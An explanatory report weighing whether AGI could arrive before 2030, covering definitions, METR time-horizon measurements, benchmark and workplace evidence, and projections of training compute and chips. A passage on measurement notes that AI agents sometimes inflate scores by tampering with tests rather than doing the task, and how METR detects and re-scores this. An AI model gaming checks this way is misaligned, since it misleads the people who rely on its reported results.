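# Could artificial general intelligence arrive within a few years? How to judge the claim

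## What is being claimed: AGI, a few years, and a first full training run

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). As late as 2014, AGI within five years seemed very unlikely. The heads of the leading AI companies now describe it as close. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (last updated October 2026), collects their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that, if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June, "We're only a few years out now."

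To check a statement like that, we need to know which abilities would count as AGI and which years count as a few. We also need to know what it means for a training run to work, especially the first one at a new size, because AI systems come from enormous training runs.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the process of setting those numbers.

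Developers start with pilot runs, which are small training runs that test a recipe: the design of the network, the mix of data, and the settings that control how fast the parameters change. A bad idea wastes little money or computing time at this stage, and the results let developers predict how the same recipe will behave at a much larger size.

The next step is the full training run, which is the complete training of the model at its intended size. It begins with pretraining, in which the network receives a piece of data, such as the opening words of a sentence, and predicts what comes next. A program scores that prediction against the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that should improve the score. This process repeats for trillions of pieces of data.

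A pretrained model is good at continuing text, including bad text, and post-training makes it useful. In one form of post-training, human raters compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours singles out another form as crucial, in which the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles. It writes out a chain of reasoning, and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. This reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now takes most of it.

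The developer then tests the model to measure what it can do and to look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and may send it back for more post-training. The last stage, release, is optional. A developer can withhold a finished model or use it only inside the company, so a system may exist for months before the public has access to it.

### Four terms for counting compute

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a toy model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

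A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Suppose three pilot runs, at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, end with errors of 2.70, 2.60 and 2.51. (These numbers are invented, but real curves often have this shape.) They fit the formula

error = 1.70 + (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.046),

where C is the compute in FLOP. The 1.70 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The part above the floor shrinks by a tenth each time compute grows tenfold, so for a full run of 10²³ FLOP the formula gives an error of 2.43.

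Now suppose a better recipe reaches 2.43 with 5 × 10²² FLOP. It halves the compute needed for the same result, so it has a compute multiplier of 2. Effective compute is training compute times all the multipliers a developer has accumulated. With 10²³ FLOP and two improvements worth 2 and 1.5, effective compute is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, provided the two gains do not overlap. Growth rates multiply in the same way, so 80,000 Hours combines a fourfold yearly rise in compute with a threefold yearly rise in efficiency to get a twelvefold yearly rise in effective compute.

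None of these quantities measures ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that scaling laws have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down. It also leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential or only linear growth in capabilities. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from this uncertainty.

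### Why a date needs a definition

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. OpenAI itself made no official declaration.

Such remarks are hard to refute or confirm. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological test batteries, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without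 evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date, but whether current systems count as AGI still depends on the definition.

Forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined and how the question is framed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Different framings of a single definition shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions do not explain all of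 the disagreement.

### Jobs, abilities and milestones

The best-known job-based definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because it tracks what most people care about, which is whether AI can do the work. But "most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and it is unclear whether physical work counts. Because "systems" is plural, a thousand narrow programs, each good at one occupation, might also satisfy the definition without any of them being general.

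*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following a standard theory from human intelligence testing, and gives each a weight of 10%. The domains include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A high total can hide such a gap, because an AI with zero in long-term memory storage and perfect marks in the other nine domains would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say it would still suffer from a disabling "amnesia".

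Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, rather than giving it a single total. They would compare each score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scores below the sample's median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. This is a better design for finding weaknesses, but many of the tests it needs did not exist when they wrote. They found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

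Neither battery measures professional skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say outright that their score does not directly predict automation.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has largely stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses more precise milestones instead, and three of them matter most here.

An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company can meet this condition while still depending heavily on its engineers. Suppose the engineers without AI produce 100 units of work, the AI without engineers produces 110, and the two together produce 300. The company would choose to keep the AI, so the milestone has been reached, but it would still lose nearly two-thirds of its output if it laid off the engineers.

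A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such an AI needs coding skill and what the group calls research taste, which is the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the 2025 model's test, the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the same milestone less precisely, as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Automating the last 5% might take a while, so requiring all of it could mean a later date.

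A system can pass one of these standards and fail another:

| Standard | A system that could pass | Where it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A collection of specialised programs that together outperform people at most paid work | The ability batteries, because no single program has the range |
| The battery of Hendrycks and colleagues | A versatile generalist with an educated adult's knowledge and memory | TED-AI, for lack of professional expertise |
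| Automated Coder | An excellent programmer that retains nothing between sessions | The ability batteries, on memory |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A brilliant machine-learning researcher that is poor at law and medicine | TED-AI |
| TED-AI | An AI that can do any desk job but has no robot body | The charter, if enough of the valuable work is physical |

AGI as defined at the start of this report means matching or exceeding skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, excluding physical labour. This is closest to TED-AI but somewhat easier to reach, because it compares AI with competent professionals rather than the best in the field. It is much harder to reach than an Automated Coder.

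Two further choices affect the date. We count AGI as having arrived when a developer has a system that can do the work, even if no one has released it or reorganised an economy around it. We also judge the whole system, including its tools and memory, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. The software around a model can greatly change its results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard surrounding software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society.

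### "A few years" means before the end of 2029

That leaves a little over three years from December 2026. The window includes the most aggressive forecasts. For example, Lifland and colleagues expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

A few years from now is also about when many forecasters expect conditions to change. AI's progress has relied on exponential growth in spending, chips and research staff, and such growth reaches its limits quickly. A budget that triples every year is 27 times larger after three years and 729 times larger after six. 80,000 Hours argues that investment in compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will be able to sustain its own progress, for instance by doing AI research, or progress will start to slow. If that is right, the chance of AGI in any single year is unusually high while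 these inputs are still growing, and a forecaster who reaches 2031 without AGI should lower the yearly odds instead of moving the old prediction to a later date.

The argument is weaker as a claim about a particular year. Better algorithms can keep raising effective compute after budgets stop growing, and new sources of progress have appeared every couple of years. 80,000 Hours itself gives AGI by 2035 a better than even chance, which would make little sense if progress stopped in 2030.

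### Three ways for a full training run to succeed

"The run will work" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

1. *The run finishes without breaking.* Training at the frontier keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Chips fail, software has bugs, and the prediction error can suddenly shoot up. A run succeeds in this sense if the engineers get it to its planned end with a usable model.
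2. *The run reaches the predicted error.* The finished model is as good at prediction as the scaling law from the pilot runs implied.
3. *The run yields AGI.* The system that comes out of pretraining and post-training, with its tools, meets the definition of AGI without another run at that scale.

A run can finish without reaching the predicted error. In the invented example above, the forecast for 10²³ FLOP was an error of 2.43. If the run ends at 2.46, that small difference means the developer has in effect wasted 60% of the compute, because on the same curve an error of 2.46 needed only about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

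Getting from predicted error to AGI is a different kind of step, because scaling laws don't predict whether a model can hold down a job. Post-training can also change what a model can do without any new pretraining. In 2024 OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, GPT-4o. o1 scored 70% on a set of difficult science questions, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. The predicted error covers only pretraining, which now uses the smaller share of training compute, so a developer could match the prediction exactly and still have most of the work left. A run whose error is slightly higher than predicted might still yield AGI after good post-training.

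The word "first" matters because training at a new scale is expensive. Amodei has projected that training a model as far beyond GPT-4 in effective compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion. Few developers can pay for several such runs while they learn from their mistakes, so a forecast of AGI before 2030 depends partly on how often the first attempt at a new scale succeeds, and in which of the three senses.

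## Measuring how far current systems are from the milestone

How much a new training run has to achieve depends on how close existing systems are to AGI, which no test measures directly. The most widely used substitute is the time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. It comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

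### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

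An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software to run it, then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success at a task and t is how long the task takes a human. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which p equals 50% and 80%.

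Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives its horizons as 14 hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80%. Those two points make β about 0.36, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by roughly 30%. The same curve gives a 41% chance of success on a 28-hour task and a 90% chance on a task of about 13 minutes.

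A 14-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success on a particular 14-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

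### The tasks are running out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of about five hours. The last model METR added before revising the tests again, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours as of March 2026.

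The figure includes "or more" because METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks. To locate the point where an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails, and few were left. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and that METR had timed humans on just five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a little below Todd's, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers about the figure in a remark quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

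In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Longer tasks help, but they are expensive to build and to time. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several professionals for a month each, and some of them would fail the task.

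### Extrapolating to a month and a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 to 2,000 takes 7.0.

The doubling time is harder to determine. METR's January 2026 revision gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates about three and a half months (105 days) for recent models. It predicts that progress will probably then slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been multiplying the compute they spend on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so for long. The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026.

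| Doubling time | Working month, 50% success | Working year, 50% success | Working year, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 days throughout | March 2027 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| 105 days until the end of 2026, then 7 months | May 2027 | June 2029 | September 2031 |
| 7 months throughout | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2032 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays at one-fourteenth of the 50% horizon, as in Todd's figures for Opus 4.6.

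On the fast trend, AI completes half of year-long software tasks well before the end of 2029, and on the old trend it does so a few months after that date. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, every date moves earlier by one doubling time. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, so not knowing that one model's true horizon makes the projected dates uncertain by about a year, even on the fast trend.

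Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data gives a reason to doubt the fast rate. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger improvement. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4o in May 2024, at about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour. This could have made progress since 2024 look faster than it was. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. It then rose even faster, to at least 16 hours in about four months, so the expected slowdown had not arrived by March 2026.

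Some people expect the trend to speed up instead. As Todd describes the argument, an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months, so later doublings should come more easily. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that people don't work like that, because a junior developer who handles multi-week features well isn't necessarily ready to guide a huge project for years. If long projects need judgement that short ones don't, later doublings could be harder than earlier ones.

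### Did progress speed up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used four measures of capability to test whether progress was accelerating. Three were METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The fourth was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so models can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks.

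Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how far the curve missed the next six months of results, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

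Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The test uses the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The result favours the shorter doubling times in the table over the old seven-month trend, but gives no strong reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

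WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may be much weaker in other areas.

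An index like Epoch AI's is also more useful for comparing models than for measuring the distance to AGI, because nobody knows what score AGI would get. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Anthropic's in-house version of the index has the same problem. Time horizons at least have a natural unit, but a one-year horizon on software tasks would still not amount to AGI.

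### From benchmark tasks to jobs

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised or documented to use, and the agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

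METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, where the data are less robust. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed widely between areas. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. AGI requires skill at nearly all cognitive work, so its arrival date depends on the areas that lag behind as much as on software.

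An agent can also inflate its score by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests. METR searches for this with language models, keywords and human reviewers, and re-scores the runs where it finds cheating. A few undetected cases matter because the success curve is so flat. Suppose Opus 4.6's true success rate on 14-hour tasks was 40%, and undetected cheating raised it to 50%. If cheating shifted the whole curve in the same way, the true horizon would be about six and a half hours.

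Reliability also matters. An AI that succeeds half the time is useful when someone can easily check its work and try again, as programmers often can, but much less useful when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. An AI that gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time will complete the whole project only 11% of the time, unless something catches its errors along the way. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two had begun to separate. Opus 4.6 was well above the earlier trend at 50% but roughly on trend at 80%. Measurement noise may explain the difference, but if it doesn't, reliable AI is arriving later than the headline chart suggests.

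Models look weakest on the work that is hardest to score. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, as its own researchers normally do, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on models a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are too coarse for a trend line, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Collections of self-contained tasks might also fail to reveal that an ability, such as learning on the job, is missing altogether.

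### Evidence from paid work and company records

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals were paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

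This is the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be graded automatically. In 2025, that 2.5% supported the claim that AI was good at benchmarks but useless at paid work, and thirteen months later it was out of date. The best model still falls short on most of the projects, though. Freelance work is also unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written a brief and decided what the finished product should be, whereas much of a salaried job consists of working that out.

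AI companies' internal records give a closer picture of ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon on real work at roughly two and a half hours, although METR had already measured a horizon of 16 hours or more on its own tasks in March.

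The gap is larger at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that METR's method would give the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Using the same models on both sides of the comparison reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

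These ratios are probably too high as a measure of what the AI lacks. They are based on horizons that Naam extrapolated from another index, and employees sometimes hand over tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and still concludes that forecasters have badly overestimated AI's ability to do real work. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the direction of the gap is hard to dispute.

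Naam's claim that the gap is growing is less certain. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If their success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's does, that rise equals nearly three doublings of the horizon in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's recent trend. Both results can be true if AI is getting better at hard tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on easy ones.

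### How much weight the trend can bear

The trend in time horizons has held up under repeated tests, which gives its defenders a good reply to many of these criticisms. When METR revised a large part of its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, yet the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian criticize the scale but do not dispute the exponential growth. Forecasters who trusted the trend have also tended to be too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted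 a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March considered that forecast much too conservative.

This is strong evidence about the rate of progress on software tasks. It is weaker evidence about other work, because the old and new collections share many tasks and nearly all of them involve software. A flaw common to all the tasks, such as clean scoring, would remain in every revision. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong. The public data cannot rule this out.

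A reasonable compromise is to combine METR's growth rate with a starting point from real work. If the 50% time horizon starts at OpenAI's two and a half hours in October 2026 and doubles every 105 days, it reaches a working month in mid-2028 and a working year in mid-2029. At the same rate, the 80% horizon, which starts at 12 minutes, reaches a month in the summer of 2029 and a year in the summer of 2030. If each doubling takes seven months, even the 50% horizon doesn't reach a year until 2032.

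AI systems will reach a year-long horizon on real research work before 2030 only if the fast trend continues for almost three more years and a 50% success rate is good enough. The second condition is less demanding than it sounds, because skilled people also fail at long projects. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, and when ErnestScribbler accounted for them, the AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

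## Checking whether there is enough compute

The fast trend in time horizons can last three more years only if its causes persist, and one of the main causes has been growth in compute. A developer needs compute for experiments, for the full training run, and for running copies of the finished model. Forecasts usually include only the full training run, which tends to use the least compute of the three.

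### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch based the estimate on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and on the likely training costs of the models it released.

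MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses those figures to check whether OpenAI was unusual in spending a small share of its research compute budget on final runs. It converts the FLOP used to train each model into dollars, using assumed chip prices and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of models, and falls to about 12% without that family. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

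A company that copies others may need fewer experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. That might explain why MiniMax spent a higher share of its compute budget on final runs, although three companies are too few to show a pattern. The first developer to reach AGI will have nobody to copy, so OpenAI's ratio of about ten dollars of research compute for every dollar spent on final runs is the safer guide.

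Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, which means running finished models, including to serve customers. The boundary between the two is getting less clear because models now do some of the research. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

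The compute needed to run copies of an AGI matters least to when AGI arrives, because one working system is enough and hardware that can train it can run many copies. Suppose the system uses a trillion parameters for each token it writes. At two FLOP per parameter, writing 50 tokens a second takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 10% utilisation each chip runs one copy. A developer that trained the system on a million H100s could then run a million copies. If the system needed a thousand parallel attempts to do each task reliably, those chips could still do the work of a thousand people.

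### What the largest runs use now

The largest published estimate of training compute is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The estimate comes from Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so someone may already have trained a model with more compute.

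Anthropic's training runs seem to be much smaller. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, or prediction error, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models had set new records.

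*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure covers post-training as well as pretraining. The figure applies to individual models, not to Anthropic's research as a whole, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. It also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ in cost by a factor of two.

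### Projecting the largest run to 2029

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The table applies that rate to GPT-6 Astra and adds a slower projection for comparison.

| Date | Largest run at 4.3-fold growth (FLOP) | H100s needed for four months | Rental cost | Largest run at threefold growth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.24 million | $1.4 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
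| Late 2027 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1 million | $4.5 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Late 2028 | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.3 million | $15 billion | 8.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Late 2029 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 19 million | $50 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |

The chip counts assume that an H100 at 40% utilisation delivers about 10²¹ FLOP a month, a rule of thumb from *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*. The costs are for the 4.3-fold projection. They assume $2 per H100-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu use, and a 30% yearly improvement in compute per dollar.

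Threefold annual growth in training compute may be the better guide. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*. GPT-6 Astra used 47 times as much three and a half years later, so OpenAI's training compute tripled each year on average. The growth was uneven, since GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted a return to the earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". GPT-6 Astra's training compute fits the first half of that prediction.

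Anthropic's plans also suggest slower growth. Nesov notes that the company has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027 and guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well below the table's figures for late 2027.

### What a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take

OpenAI used to multiply training compute by about 100 with each whole-number generation of GPT. Two such steps up from GPT-4 would be 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, over 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 4.3-fold a year would get there in the spring of 2030. In 2025 Nesov estimated what it would take to do it in 2028, with racks that Nvidia planned to sell in 2027:

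1. One rack holds 576 processor dies. Each performs nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the rack has a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁸.
2. At 40% utilisation, the rack delivers 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
3. Four months is about 10.5 million seconds, so each rack contributes 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the run.
4. Dividing 2 × 10²⁹ by that figure gives about 30,000 racks.
5. At $12 million per rack, including its share of the buildings and networks, the system costs about $360 billion.

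That is the price of building the system, which would still be usable after the run. If it lasts four years, a four-month run takes up a twelfth of its life, which comes to $30 billion plus electricity. The table's method gives a higher figure, about $110 billion for a run of this size in 2030, because rental prices include the owner's profit and Nesov expects the new racks to be far cheaper per operation than current chips. Either way, someone has to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before training starts.

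### Chips and electricity

A run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2029 would occupy the equivalent of 19 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that this stock had tripled during the year. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and its computing power had been growing fourfold a year.

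Developers can increase their compute faster than the chip industry increases its output for a while by taking a larger share of that output. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. On those numbers, they could keep growing at that rate until at least 2030. They would have to slow down sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division expanded just as fast.

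A developer can also give its largest run a bigger share of its own chips. By the rule of thumb above, training GPT-6 Astra took about 235,000 H100s for four months, or 13% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If that fleet grows fourfold in 2026, then 2.5-fold, twofold and 1.5-fold in the following years, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. A run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then take more than a third of the fleet for four months. Such a run is therefore possible even if the fleet's growth slows this markedly, but it would displace most of the company's experiments or many of its customers.

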